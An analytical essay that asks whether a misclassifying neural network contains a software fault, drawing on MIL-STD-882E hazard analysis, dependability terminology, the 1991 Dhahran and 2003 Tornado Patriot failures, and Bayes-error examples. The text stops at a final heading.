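# Whether a misclassifying neural network contains a software fault

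## How system safety deals with software, and what counts as a fault

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies how a system could kill or injure people or destroy property, and removes or reduces those dangers before anyone depends on the system. US military programs practise it under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard that covers hardware and software from design to disposal. System safety engineers expect dangerous software behaviour to have a cause that they can find by analysis and a developer can correct. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, put that expectation in doubt. A network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples instead of an engineer choosing each one.

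Suppose a neural network on a reconnaissance drone sorts vehicles into classes and labels a civilian truck as a military vehicle. An investigator finds that the computer worked properly, every instruction ran as written, and no weight has a value that anyone could single out as wrong. The investigator must still enter a cause in the hazard log, and the options in the sample log in an appendix to the standard are hardware, software and operator. It is not obvious what the investigator would mean by entering "software", which seems the natural choice, or what a developer should then fix. A neutral word for the event is "misclassification", which means a wrong label for one input, whether or not anything was at fault.

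### From hazard to accepted risk

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. In the truck case, the mishap would be an attack that kills the driver, and the hazard would be that people or weapons may act on a label that identifies a civilian vehicle as a target. Analysts might record the misclassification itself as the causal factor or look for a mechanism behind it.

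After a program has documented its approach and listed its hazards, it rates each hazard for severity and probability. The severity categories are Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible, and Catastrophic covers any possible death and any loss of $10 million or more. The probability levels run from A, Frequent, to E, Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, F, is for hazards that the program has eliminated. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. The truck hazard could kill someone, so it is Catastrophic, and its risk is High if the mishap is Frequent, Probable or Occasional, Serious if it is Remote, and Medium if it is Improbable. The risk falls below Medium only if the program eliminates the hazard, and under the standard a program cannot claim level F on the basis of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment.

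Programs then choose measures against the hazard in a fixed order of precedence, from most to least effective:

1. Select a design that removes the hazard. The drone's designers could keep the network's labels out of targeting altogether.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely. Retraining the network would come here.
3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the sequence of events, such as a second, independent sensor that has to agree before anything happens.
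4. Add a warning device, for instance an alert when the network's scores for two classes lie close together.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid using these alone.

After that, the program verifies that the measures are in place and validates that they work, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Some risk usually remains. Before the program exposes people to it, an official with the proper authority must accept it, and a representative of the users must formally concur if the risk is Serious or High. Mishap reports from the field can reopen the assessment later. None of these steps depends on anyone finding a fault, so a program may field a classifier known to misclassify sometimes, provided that the right person has accepted the risk.

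### The separate route for software

Engineers can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part will fail from the record of similar parts. According to the Department of Defense standard, however, determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data", because software is generally specific to its application and engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

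Programs consider how much control the software has instead of probability. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new software section, Smith (2012) described four steps. Analysts start with an identified hazard and its risk. They then assign a software control category based on how far the software controls that hazard. They combine this category with the severity of the mishap to get a software criticality index, which determines the level of rigor, meaning the depth of analysis and testing the function must receive. Finally, they check whether the program carried out those tasks and use the results to reassess the risk. For a mishap that could kill, the steps work out as follows.

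| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | The same |
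| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need someone or something else to complete them, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
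| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls anything safety-significant nor informs anyone about it | 5 | None |

An index of 1 means that the program should spend more on analysis and testing, but the index does not measure risk or the quality of the design. If a program with an index of 1 leaves the analysis or testing undone, it must record a High contribution to risk, and the program manager decides whether to pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, describes the tasks in detail.

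The same truck network, with the same weights and misclassifications, could fall in any of the first four rows. It belongs in category 1 if a weapon fires based on its label with no time for anyone to step in, but it may belong in category 3 if an analyst on the ground weighs the label against several independent sources.

A program could complete the code analysis required for index 1, find nothing, and still have the hazard. A neural network's code consists largely of instructions to multiply, add and pass the results on, and these would look the same in a network that classified every truck correctly. Only testing on pictures of trucks would be likely to expose the hazard. For similar reasons, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers safety-critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, argues that engineers should not treat machine-learning software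 as "classical" software.

A classifier also differs from ordinary software in having a measured error rate, the share of test images that it misclassifies, which seems to help the analyst. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a critique of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, points out that engineers design machine-learning components knowing that these have an error rate and will periodically fail. An analyst might be tempted to use that rate as the probability that the standard treats as unobtainable.

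An error rate measured on test images applies in the field only so far as the field resembles those images. The probability level also depends on the unit of exposure. The standard's own guidance expresses probability as the number of mishaps per exposure, which may be a flight hour, a missile firing or the life of one item. If a network misclassifies one image in 100,000 and a drone processes 20,000 images per flight, the rate per image falls within the example range for Remote, but the rate per flight is 0.2, which would be Frequent if each misclassification led to a mishap. Most would not, and how many do depends on the people and equipment that receive the label.

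### What the wording covers, and which edition is current

The Department of Defense's mandatory definition of a causal factor is "one or several mechanisms that trigger the hazard that may result in a mishap". It includes no reference to a defect, a mistake or a departure from specification. A network that gives the wrong label because of how its weights combine with a certain pattern of pixels is a mechanism in the ordinary sense of the word. Under this definition, the investigator can enter the misclassification as a causal factor without accusing anyone of building anything wrongly.

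The definition of software is just as broad, covering "computer instructions and computer data" that together enable a computer to perform its functions. The weights are computer data, and the network does nothing useful without them. So finding that the code ran as written does not show that the software is free of faults, because the code is only part of the software. It is less clear whether the training pictures also count as software, since the drone never loads them.

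Other passages tend to call for more specific causes. The mandatory section on software requires hazard analysis to identify and mitigate the "exact software contributors" to hazards and mishaps. Appendix B is non-mandatory guidance, but its Table B-I goes further. It gives criteria for rating software causes from High to Low, and the entry above them reads "a software implementation or software design defect". Whether that phrase fits a learned component is a question for the military hazard record. Smith told the 2012 conference that this was the table to use for assessing software's contribution to risk, so it may matter more in practice than its formal status suggests. The mandatory list of data for the log, however, includes hazards, mishaps, mitigation measures and acceptances but not causes. Task 101, an optional package of work that a contract can impose, adds the causal factor.

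All of this wording dates from May 2012, and the current edition is Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists its changes. Change 1 was meant to add the mitigation of civilian harm, so it defined that term and included it among the requirements that programs must consider. It also updated a reference to acquisition policy, made one general paragraph contractually binding and clarified another. None of the listed changes affects the definitions of causal factor and software, the section on software risk, or Table B-I. The truck would illustrate the new material, since the Pentagon action plan that prompted Change 1 also calls for measures against target misidentification.

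Revision F of MIL-STD-882 has not appeared. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a revision F only if the joint working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the active and current edition. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E.

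### How engineers train a classifier, and how it produces a label

We need to know how the network came to assign the label before we can say where a fault might be. Engineers first choose the classes, here "military vehicle", "civilian truck" and "other", and collect images for which people have recorded the correct class. They choose a structure for the network and set its weights to small random values.

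An image enters the network as a list of numbers that describe the brightness and colour of its pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products in many combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, often replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each class.

Say that a picture of a civilian truck gets a score of 2.0 for "military vehicle", 1.0 for "civilian truck" and −1.0 for "other". A standard formula called softmax converts the scores *s* into shares *p* that add up to one:

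*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

The shares come to about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. During training, the program compares them with the recorded correct class by computing a loss, usually the negative logarithm of that class's share. Here the loss is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the share had been 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01.

Next the program works out, for every weight *w*, how much the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step, of size *η*, in the direction that lowers the loss:

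*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

For the truck picture, the step changes the weights to raise the "civilian truck" score and lower the "military vehicle" score. In practice, the program averages over a batch of pictures before each step and goes through the whole collection many times. When further steps bring no improvement, the engineers freeze the weights and measure the error rate on images they kept out of training. In use, the network performs the same multiplications and additions without updating the weights, and outputs the class with the highest score.

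No one writes a rule about trucks. The procedure lowers the average error, so a step that improves the scores on a thousand pictures may worsen them on one truck. The weights are not divided by subject either. Those that contributed to this truck's wrong score also contributed to the correct scores of many other vehicles, which is why the investigator could not single out one weight.

### Fault, error and failure

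Computer scientists have a more exact vocabulary for tracing a bad outcome to its source. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and the failure of one system may be a fault in another that depends on it.

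In the truck case, the failure is the label that the network delivered. The error is the state just before it, in which "military vehicle" scored 2.0 and "civilian truck" scored 1.0, together with the intermediate numbers that produced those scores. The scores came from the weights, the weights came from the training run, and the training run used pictures that somebody collected to meet a requirement that somebody else wrote. An investigator could name a fault at any of these points, and the definition of a fault does not settle which choice is right. The word "adjudged" in the definition does imply that a person has to make the judgement and be able to defend it.

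This arguably makes it trivial to ask whether there is a fault. Every error has some cause, so every misclassification involves a fault as soon as someone judges a cause to be one. It is more useful to ask which candidate cause an engineer could change, and whether the change would remove the hazard.

The objection also assumes a failure as the start of the chain, and there may not have been one. Mislabelling the truck was a failure if the requirement was to label every vehicle correctly, but not if the requirement was to misclassify no more than two vehicles in a hundred and the network met that figure. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe the intended function, in which case the fault would lie in the requirement. A better requirement is hard to write because nobody can state in terms of pixels what makes something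 a civilian truck, and if anyone could, there would be little need for a trained network. For that reason, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends different safety requirements for functions that engineers can specify and for those that they cannot. Carmakers also use the term "functional insufficiency" for a shortcoming that can cause a hazard although nothing malfunctions, and the term applies to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

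IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts failures by how they arise. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time and results from the degradation of a physical part. A systematic failure, according to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), the commission's online entry for the term, has a deterministic relation to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate it. A note to the definitions, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, adds that engineers can quantify the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic ones, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. (A 2025 IEC draft revision of these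 definitions keeps a clause on fault, failure and error.)

A misclassification resembles both systematic and random failures. With fixed weights and a sound computer, the same image will normally get the same wrong label every time. This matches the description in the ILO Encyclopaedia, where a former chair of the commission's working group on functional safety explains that mistakes in specification or design can make a system fail on some particular combination of inputs. Yet developers do quantify the rate of misclassification, as they would the failure rate of a part that wears out. They can do this because the vehicles that drive past the camera vary randomly, even though the network's response to each one is fixed. Waiting or replacing the computer will not change the label this truck gets, so "systematic" better describes how the misclassification arises, though the IEC's remark about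 unquantifiable rates then needs qualifying.

People disputed the boundary before anyone applied it to neural networks. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply in the same thread, called the two definitions "more than a little mystifying" and considered the definition of random hardware failure incomplete, giving the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. This example is relevant to neural networks too, because their weights are stored in memory.

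### Where a fault could lie in the truck case

An investigator who wants to write something more informative than "software" has at least six places to look.

| Place | What might be wrong | What a correction would change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | It limits the overall error rate and sets no separate limit for civilian vehicles | The requirement and the tests that go with it |
| Training program | A coding mistake pairs some images with the wrong recorded class | The code, followed by retraining |
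| Training data | The collection holds few civilian trucks, or its military vehicles nearly all stand on dirt roads | The images or their recorded classes, followed by retraining |
| Weights | Training went as intended and the resulting numbers still give this truck the wrong scores | The numbers, through retraining or direct adjustment |
| Hardware | A flipped bit alters a weight, or a damaged sensor distorts the image | The part, or its protection against such events |
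| Surrounding system | A weapon or an operator acts on a single label with no independent check | The design or procedures around the network |

These candidates do not exclude one another, and the definition of causal factor allows for "one or several mechanisms", but some explain more than others. Unless the hardware was faulty, in every misclassification the weights, applied to that image, gave the wrong class the highest score. An entry that lists only the weights as the cause therefore repeats that the network misclassified the truck. It is informative only if an engineer can adjust the weights so that the network classifies the truck correctly without getting worse at anything else.

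The training program and the training data are not aboard the drone, so a reader who strictly applies the definition of software as something "used in the system" might leave both out of the record. The definition of a causal factor has no such limit, and a mistake in either would end up in the weights, which are aboard. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the training process would have failed, and that failure would have caused a fault in the network.

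The correction also need not be made where the fault is. If the training data held too few trucks, the program could collect more and retrain the network, or it could keep the network unchanged and require a second sensor to agree before anyone acts on the label. Under the order of precedence, retraining ranks above adding the sensor because it changes the design, while the sensor is an added feature. But the sensor could also catch undiscovered misclassifications that retraining on more trucks might not fix.

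## Two Patriot failures: an arithmetic fault and a misclassification by correct code

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile, and in 2003 another battery shot down an allied aircraft. Engineers had written the software by hand in both cases, so the failures show what investigators could find and developers could correct in a system without machine learning.

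### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

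When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will next appear. It then processes only the radar returns from that region, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud, and tracking continues. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile. The computer calculates the gate's position from the target's velocity and the time since the last detection.

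The computer's clock counted whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form. In binary it is 0.000110011…, with the group 0011 recurring for ever, much as 3 recurs in the decimal form of one third. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software had to cut the number short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). This is too small by about one part in a million. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the converted time fell short by

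3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far the gate would shift as the battery kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock inaccuracy (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, at which the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. Either way, the missile was well outside the gate.

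Skeel noticed that the truncation alone does not explain this. The prediction depends on the difference between two clock times, and if both run slow by one part in a million, so does the difference. For radar pulses a second apart, the gate would be off by about two millimetres. Skeel attributed the larger error to a change that programmers had made for the Gulf conflict, to help the system cope with fast ballistic missiles. They had added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but called it in only some of the half dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result included the whole accumulated error of a third of a second.

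Skeel does not name his source for this, and GAO describes only the loss of precision. But his account explains why an error of one part in a million mattered. GAO attributes the failure to a conversion too coarse for long running times, whereas Skeel attributes it to an incomplete modification of the program. He says the old conversion was harmless as long as the program used it everywhere. In both accounts, the fault is in particular instructions that a programmer could change.

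### A correction that arrived too late

The Army knew of the problem by 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. (US commanders had decided against using data recorders because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.) Project officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, a battery would reach that point after about 20 hours. The office did not use the Israeli data to calculate this limit.

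It released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long, because officials presumed nobody would run a battery that long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew the limit could have avoided the problem by restarting in time, even with the old software.

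Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape containing the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, and the battery installed it only after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

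This case fits the traditional view of software faults very well. The fault was in a specific place in the program, and anyone can check its mechanism with a calculator. The size of the error can be predicted for any running time, as the IEC's definition of a systematic failure would lead one to expect. GAO's staff and the Army could examine the fault and test the correction without firing at another Scud. GAO's staff read the assembly-language programs and the machine instructions responsible, then checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations for longer running times. The Army also ran an endurance test to make sure that long operation caused no other difficulties.

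The Army would have had to change the same few instructions whether it blamed the code or the requirement. One could argue that the requirement was at fault, because the Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and expected batteries to operate for only a few hours before moving. A shift of 7 metres after an hour was perhaps acceptable for that use. Correcting the clock also dealt with only this cause of failure. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

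### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a US Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members.

The soldiers in the Patriot battery had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. An RAF board of inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

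The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the board's findings, describes the classification. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the electronic query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many types available worldwide. ZG710 met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", given what was known about Iraq's weapons, and listed their breadth as a contributory factor. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

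The query and reply belong to a system called identification friend or foe, or IFF. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's probably was not. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

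People could also have stopped the launch. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had poor information about nearby air traffic. The board also judged the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft misclassified as a missile.

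It is unclear how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the 2003 shootings for the Army, may have been counting from a later point in the sequence. The difference matters because the crew might have been able to call another unit in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

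The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can be too high. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had wrongly classed one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, it would have produced about two false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

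### Whether the Tornado case contains a software fault

The British board used the word "fault" for the Tornado's IFF equipment but not for the classification criteria, although it wanted the criteria changed. Neither it nor the Defense Science Board reported a coding mistake, and the aircraft met the criteria programmed into the computer. The evidence is weaker here than for Dhahran, because nobody has published an inspection of the code like GAO's and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. If the code was correct, any software fault must be in the specification the programmers were given.

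Someone who places the fault in the requirement has a good case. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe the intended function, and nobody intended Patriot to shoot down friendly aircraft returning to base. The criteria also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of hostility, although exercises had already shown that IFF on friendly aircraft often failed to answer. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) write in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* that operational tests going back to the 1980s had shown that Patriot's engagement software was prone to misclassify tracks. Upgrades never satisfactorily dealt with the causes. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested that assumption.

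In a separate report on mission-critical defence software, GAO described defining requirements as a recurring problem for the Department of Defense. Some requirements were poorly defined, some kept changing, and some systems were too inflexible to be adapted to the changes.

The opposite view is that the software worked as specified, and that calling its criteria a fault is hindsight. An anti-radiation missile that the computer fails to recognise may destroy the radar and kill the soldiers beside it. Broader criteria reduce that danger but increase the danger to friendly aircraft, so whoever set them had to accept some risk of each. Criteria that cover missiles from all over the world might be sensible for an army that does not know where it will fight next. The same criteria would also have given the right result that night if the Tornado's IFF had replied, so one could argue that the fault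 was in the aircraft.

But the trade-off justifies the criteria only if someone weighed it for the war in question. The board called the criteria "generic" and complained that they did not reflect what was known about Iraq. A working IFF would have hidden this weakness, but the next aircraft with a failed transponder would have been in the same danger.

No one has reported a software fault in the Tornado case if the term means a departure from the program's specification, but the specification itself is a strong candidate if the term also covers specifications that don't suit the job. This disagreement is largely about a word, since people on either side could accept the same account of the night and recommend the same changes. The case shows that a system can misclassify without a coding fault or any machine learning, so the absence of a coding fault in the drone's network is not in itself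 new.

### What the Army changed afterwards

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted to review any launch before it happened. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later in the war, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot.

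Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report for a different version, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. In both versions, the new precaution did not prevent a second shooting. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented it either, since the wrong label this time was "ballistic missile" and, on Hawley's account, the track given that label was false.

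The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. This removed the danger to aircraft but undermined Patriot's role in missile defence, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire.

The Army also developed a new version of the software, PDB-6, to address many of the deficiencies exposed in 2003. When a unit tested it in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire shootings, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The unit had been poorly trained, so it is unclear from the test how much of this was due to the software. In *Patriot Wars* Hawley adds that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Fourteen years after the Tornado shootdown,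 the U.S. Army's *Patriot Product Improvement* (2017), a budget document, included $9 million for work on identification, partly to "further mitigate misclassification and fratricide risk".

Some of the protection now comes from procedure. According to Brookings, which cites an Army manual, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They may use either manual or automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. An aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile would presumably fall under the rule for missiles, so the restriction does less to prevent another accident like the loss of ZG710 than it seems to.

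### Criteria that people could read

The Ministry of Defence did not publish the classification criteria. Suppose they required a speed above some threshold, a descent towards the battery and no IFF reply. An engineer reading these conditions could ask which coalition aircraft would meet all three, and would soon think of a fast jet with a failed transponder descending to an airfield behind the battery. The engineer could then raise the threshold or add a condition, and work out from the revised text which flight profiles would no longer be classified as missiles.

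Because the criteria existed in this form, the British board could compare what they covered with what Iraq was known to have, and call them too broad without finding any malfunction in the computer. Reading them depended on access, however, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that the inquiry took twelve months, partly because the United States supplied technical data in a format that British systems could not easily use. The Army may be able to amend the criteria fairly quickly, since its budget document describes a "Mission Tailoring Database" that the Army updates between major software releases in response to immediate tactical concerns.

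A calculation could confirm the correction to the Dhahran fault, but showing that amended classification criteria are good enough is harder. Tighter criteria might also exclude a real anti-radiation missile, so a convincing check would include firing at a target that flies like one. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was still recommending such a flight test in its report for fiscal 2015. A year later, it reported that the Army had postponed the test until 2021 because it had no suitable target.

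## A classifier built without a mistake that still misclassifies

Patriot misclassified the Tornado using criteria that could have been better fitted to the weapons Iraq was known to have. But in some classification tasks, even the best possible classifier will give wrong labels. These tasks provide the best argument that a misclassification need not involve a fault, and an invented example with one sensor is enough to make that argument.

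### Two classes with overlapping readings

Suppose a sensor returns a single number for each object it observes, and half of the objects are threats. Readings from threats follow a normal distribution with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Readings from non-threats follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation. The engineer knows both distributions exactly, so the classifier needs no training program or training data that could contain mistakes. It only compares each reading with a threshold, and outputs "threat" if the reading is above it and "non-threat" otherwise.

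To choose the threshold, the engineer compares how often threats and non-threats produce a given reading *x*. The ratio of the two curves is

exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2) / exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2) = exp(2*x*)

This is above one for positive readings and below one for negative readings, so an object is more likely to be a threat if its reading is positive and more likely to be harmless if its reading is negative. The engineer gets the fewest wrong labels by always choosing the more likely class, which means setting the threshold at 0. A more complicated rule could differ only by choosing the less likely class for some readings, so it would do worse.

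With this threshold, the classifier misses the 15.9% of threats whose readings fall more than one standard deviation below the mean for threats. By symmetry, it raises a false alarm for 15.9% of non-threats, so its overall error rate is also 15.9%. Statisticians call the lowest error rate achievable from the given inputs the irreducible error, or Bayes error.

Some threats give a reading of −0.5. About 73% of objects with this reading are non-threats, so the classifier outputs "non-threat" and is wrong about these threats. If the engineer changed the rule to catch them, the classifier would mislabel about 73 of every 100 objects with that reading instead of 27. Four of the six places to look for a fault in the truck case are ruled out here, because there is no training program or training data, the sensor works as its maker described, and the threshold, which is the only "weight", has the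 best possible value. The remaining two are the requirement and the surrounding system.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A threshold of 0 gives the fewest wrong labels, but minimizing wrong labels is the right goal only if both kinds do equal harm. If a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the engineer should choose "threat" whenever exp(2*x*) is greater than one tenth, which puts the threshold at −ln(10)/2, or about −1.15.

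Misses fall from 15.9% to 1.6% of threats, while false alarms rise from 15.9% to 56% of non-threats. The overall error rate rises from 15.9% to 28.8%, but the expected loss falls by more than half. A harmless object with a reading of −0.5 now sets off an alarm. Someone investigating that alarm could correctly say that a higher threshold would have prevented it. But the engineer knew that most objects with this reading were harmless and accepted the false alarms to miss fewer threats.

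The error rate is an even poorer guide when threats are rare. Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University gives an example in his lecture slides *Model Quality 1*. If one person in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is wrong for only 5 people in 10,000, yet it never finds a case. Similarly, if one object in 2,000 reaching the sensor were a threat, the threshold with the lowest error rate would be about 3.8, and it would miss 99.7% of threats. The calculation would be correct, and the fault would be in a requirement that asked for the lowest error rate.

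### A second sensor

If the costs are equal again, adding a second sensor of the same quality reduces the lowest possible error rate to 7.9%, provided its random deviations are independent of the first sensor's. The average of the two readings still has a mean of +1 for threats and −1 for non-threats, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the curves overlap less.

The table gives the results for 1,000 threats and 1,000 non-threats. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, even in the rows where the engineer chose the threshold by counting both errors equally. Each figure is rounded separately.

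| Sensors | Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Missed threats | False alarms | All wrong labels | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Equal costs | 0 | 159 | 159 | 317 | 1,745 |
| One | Misses ten times as costly | −1.15 | 16 | 560 | 576 | 717 |
| Two, averaged | Equal costs | 0 | 79 | 79 | 157 | 865 |
| Two, averaged | Misses ten times as costly | −0.58 | 13 | 274 | 287 | 404 |

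No change to the one-sensor classifier could have brought its error rate below 15.9%, but adding a second sensor to the system halved it. The word "irreducible" is therefore slightly misleading, since the limit applies only to a given set of inputs. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, attribute irreducible error to all the unobservable factors that influence the true label. A second sensor makes some of those factors observable.

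The benefit depends on how independent the sensors' deviations are. If the deviations had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same fog affected both sensors, the error rate would fall only to 12.4%. If they were identical, it would stay at 15.9%. Anyone adding a sensor to reduce misclassifications would therefore have to check how correlated the deviations are.

The misclassification is still a causal factor. But if someone records the cause in the hazard log only as "software", a developer might spend months on the one part of the system that nobody can improve.

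### Whether a wrong prediction is a bug

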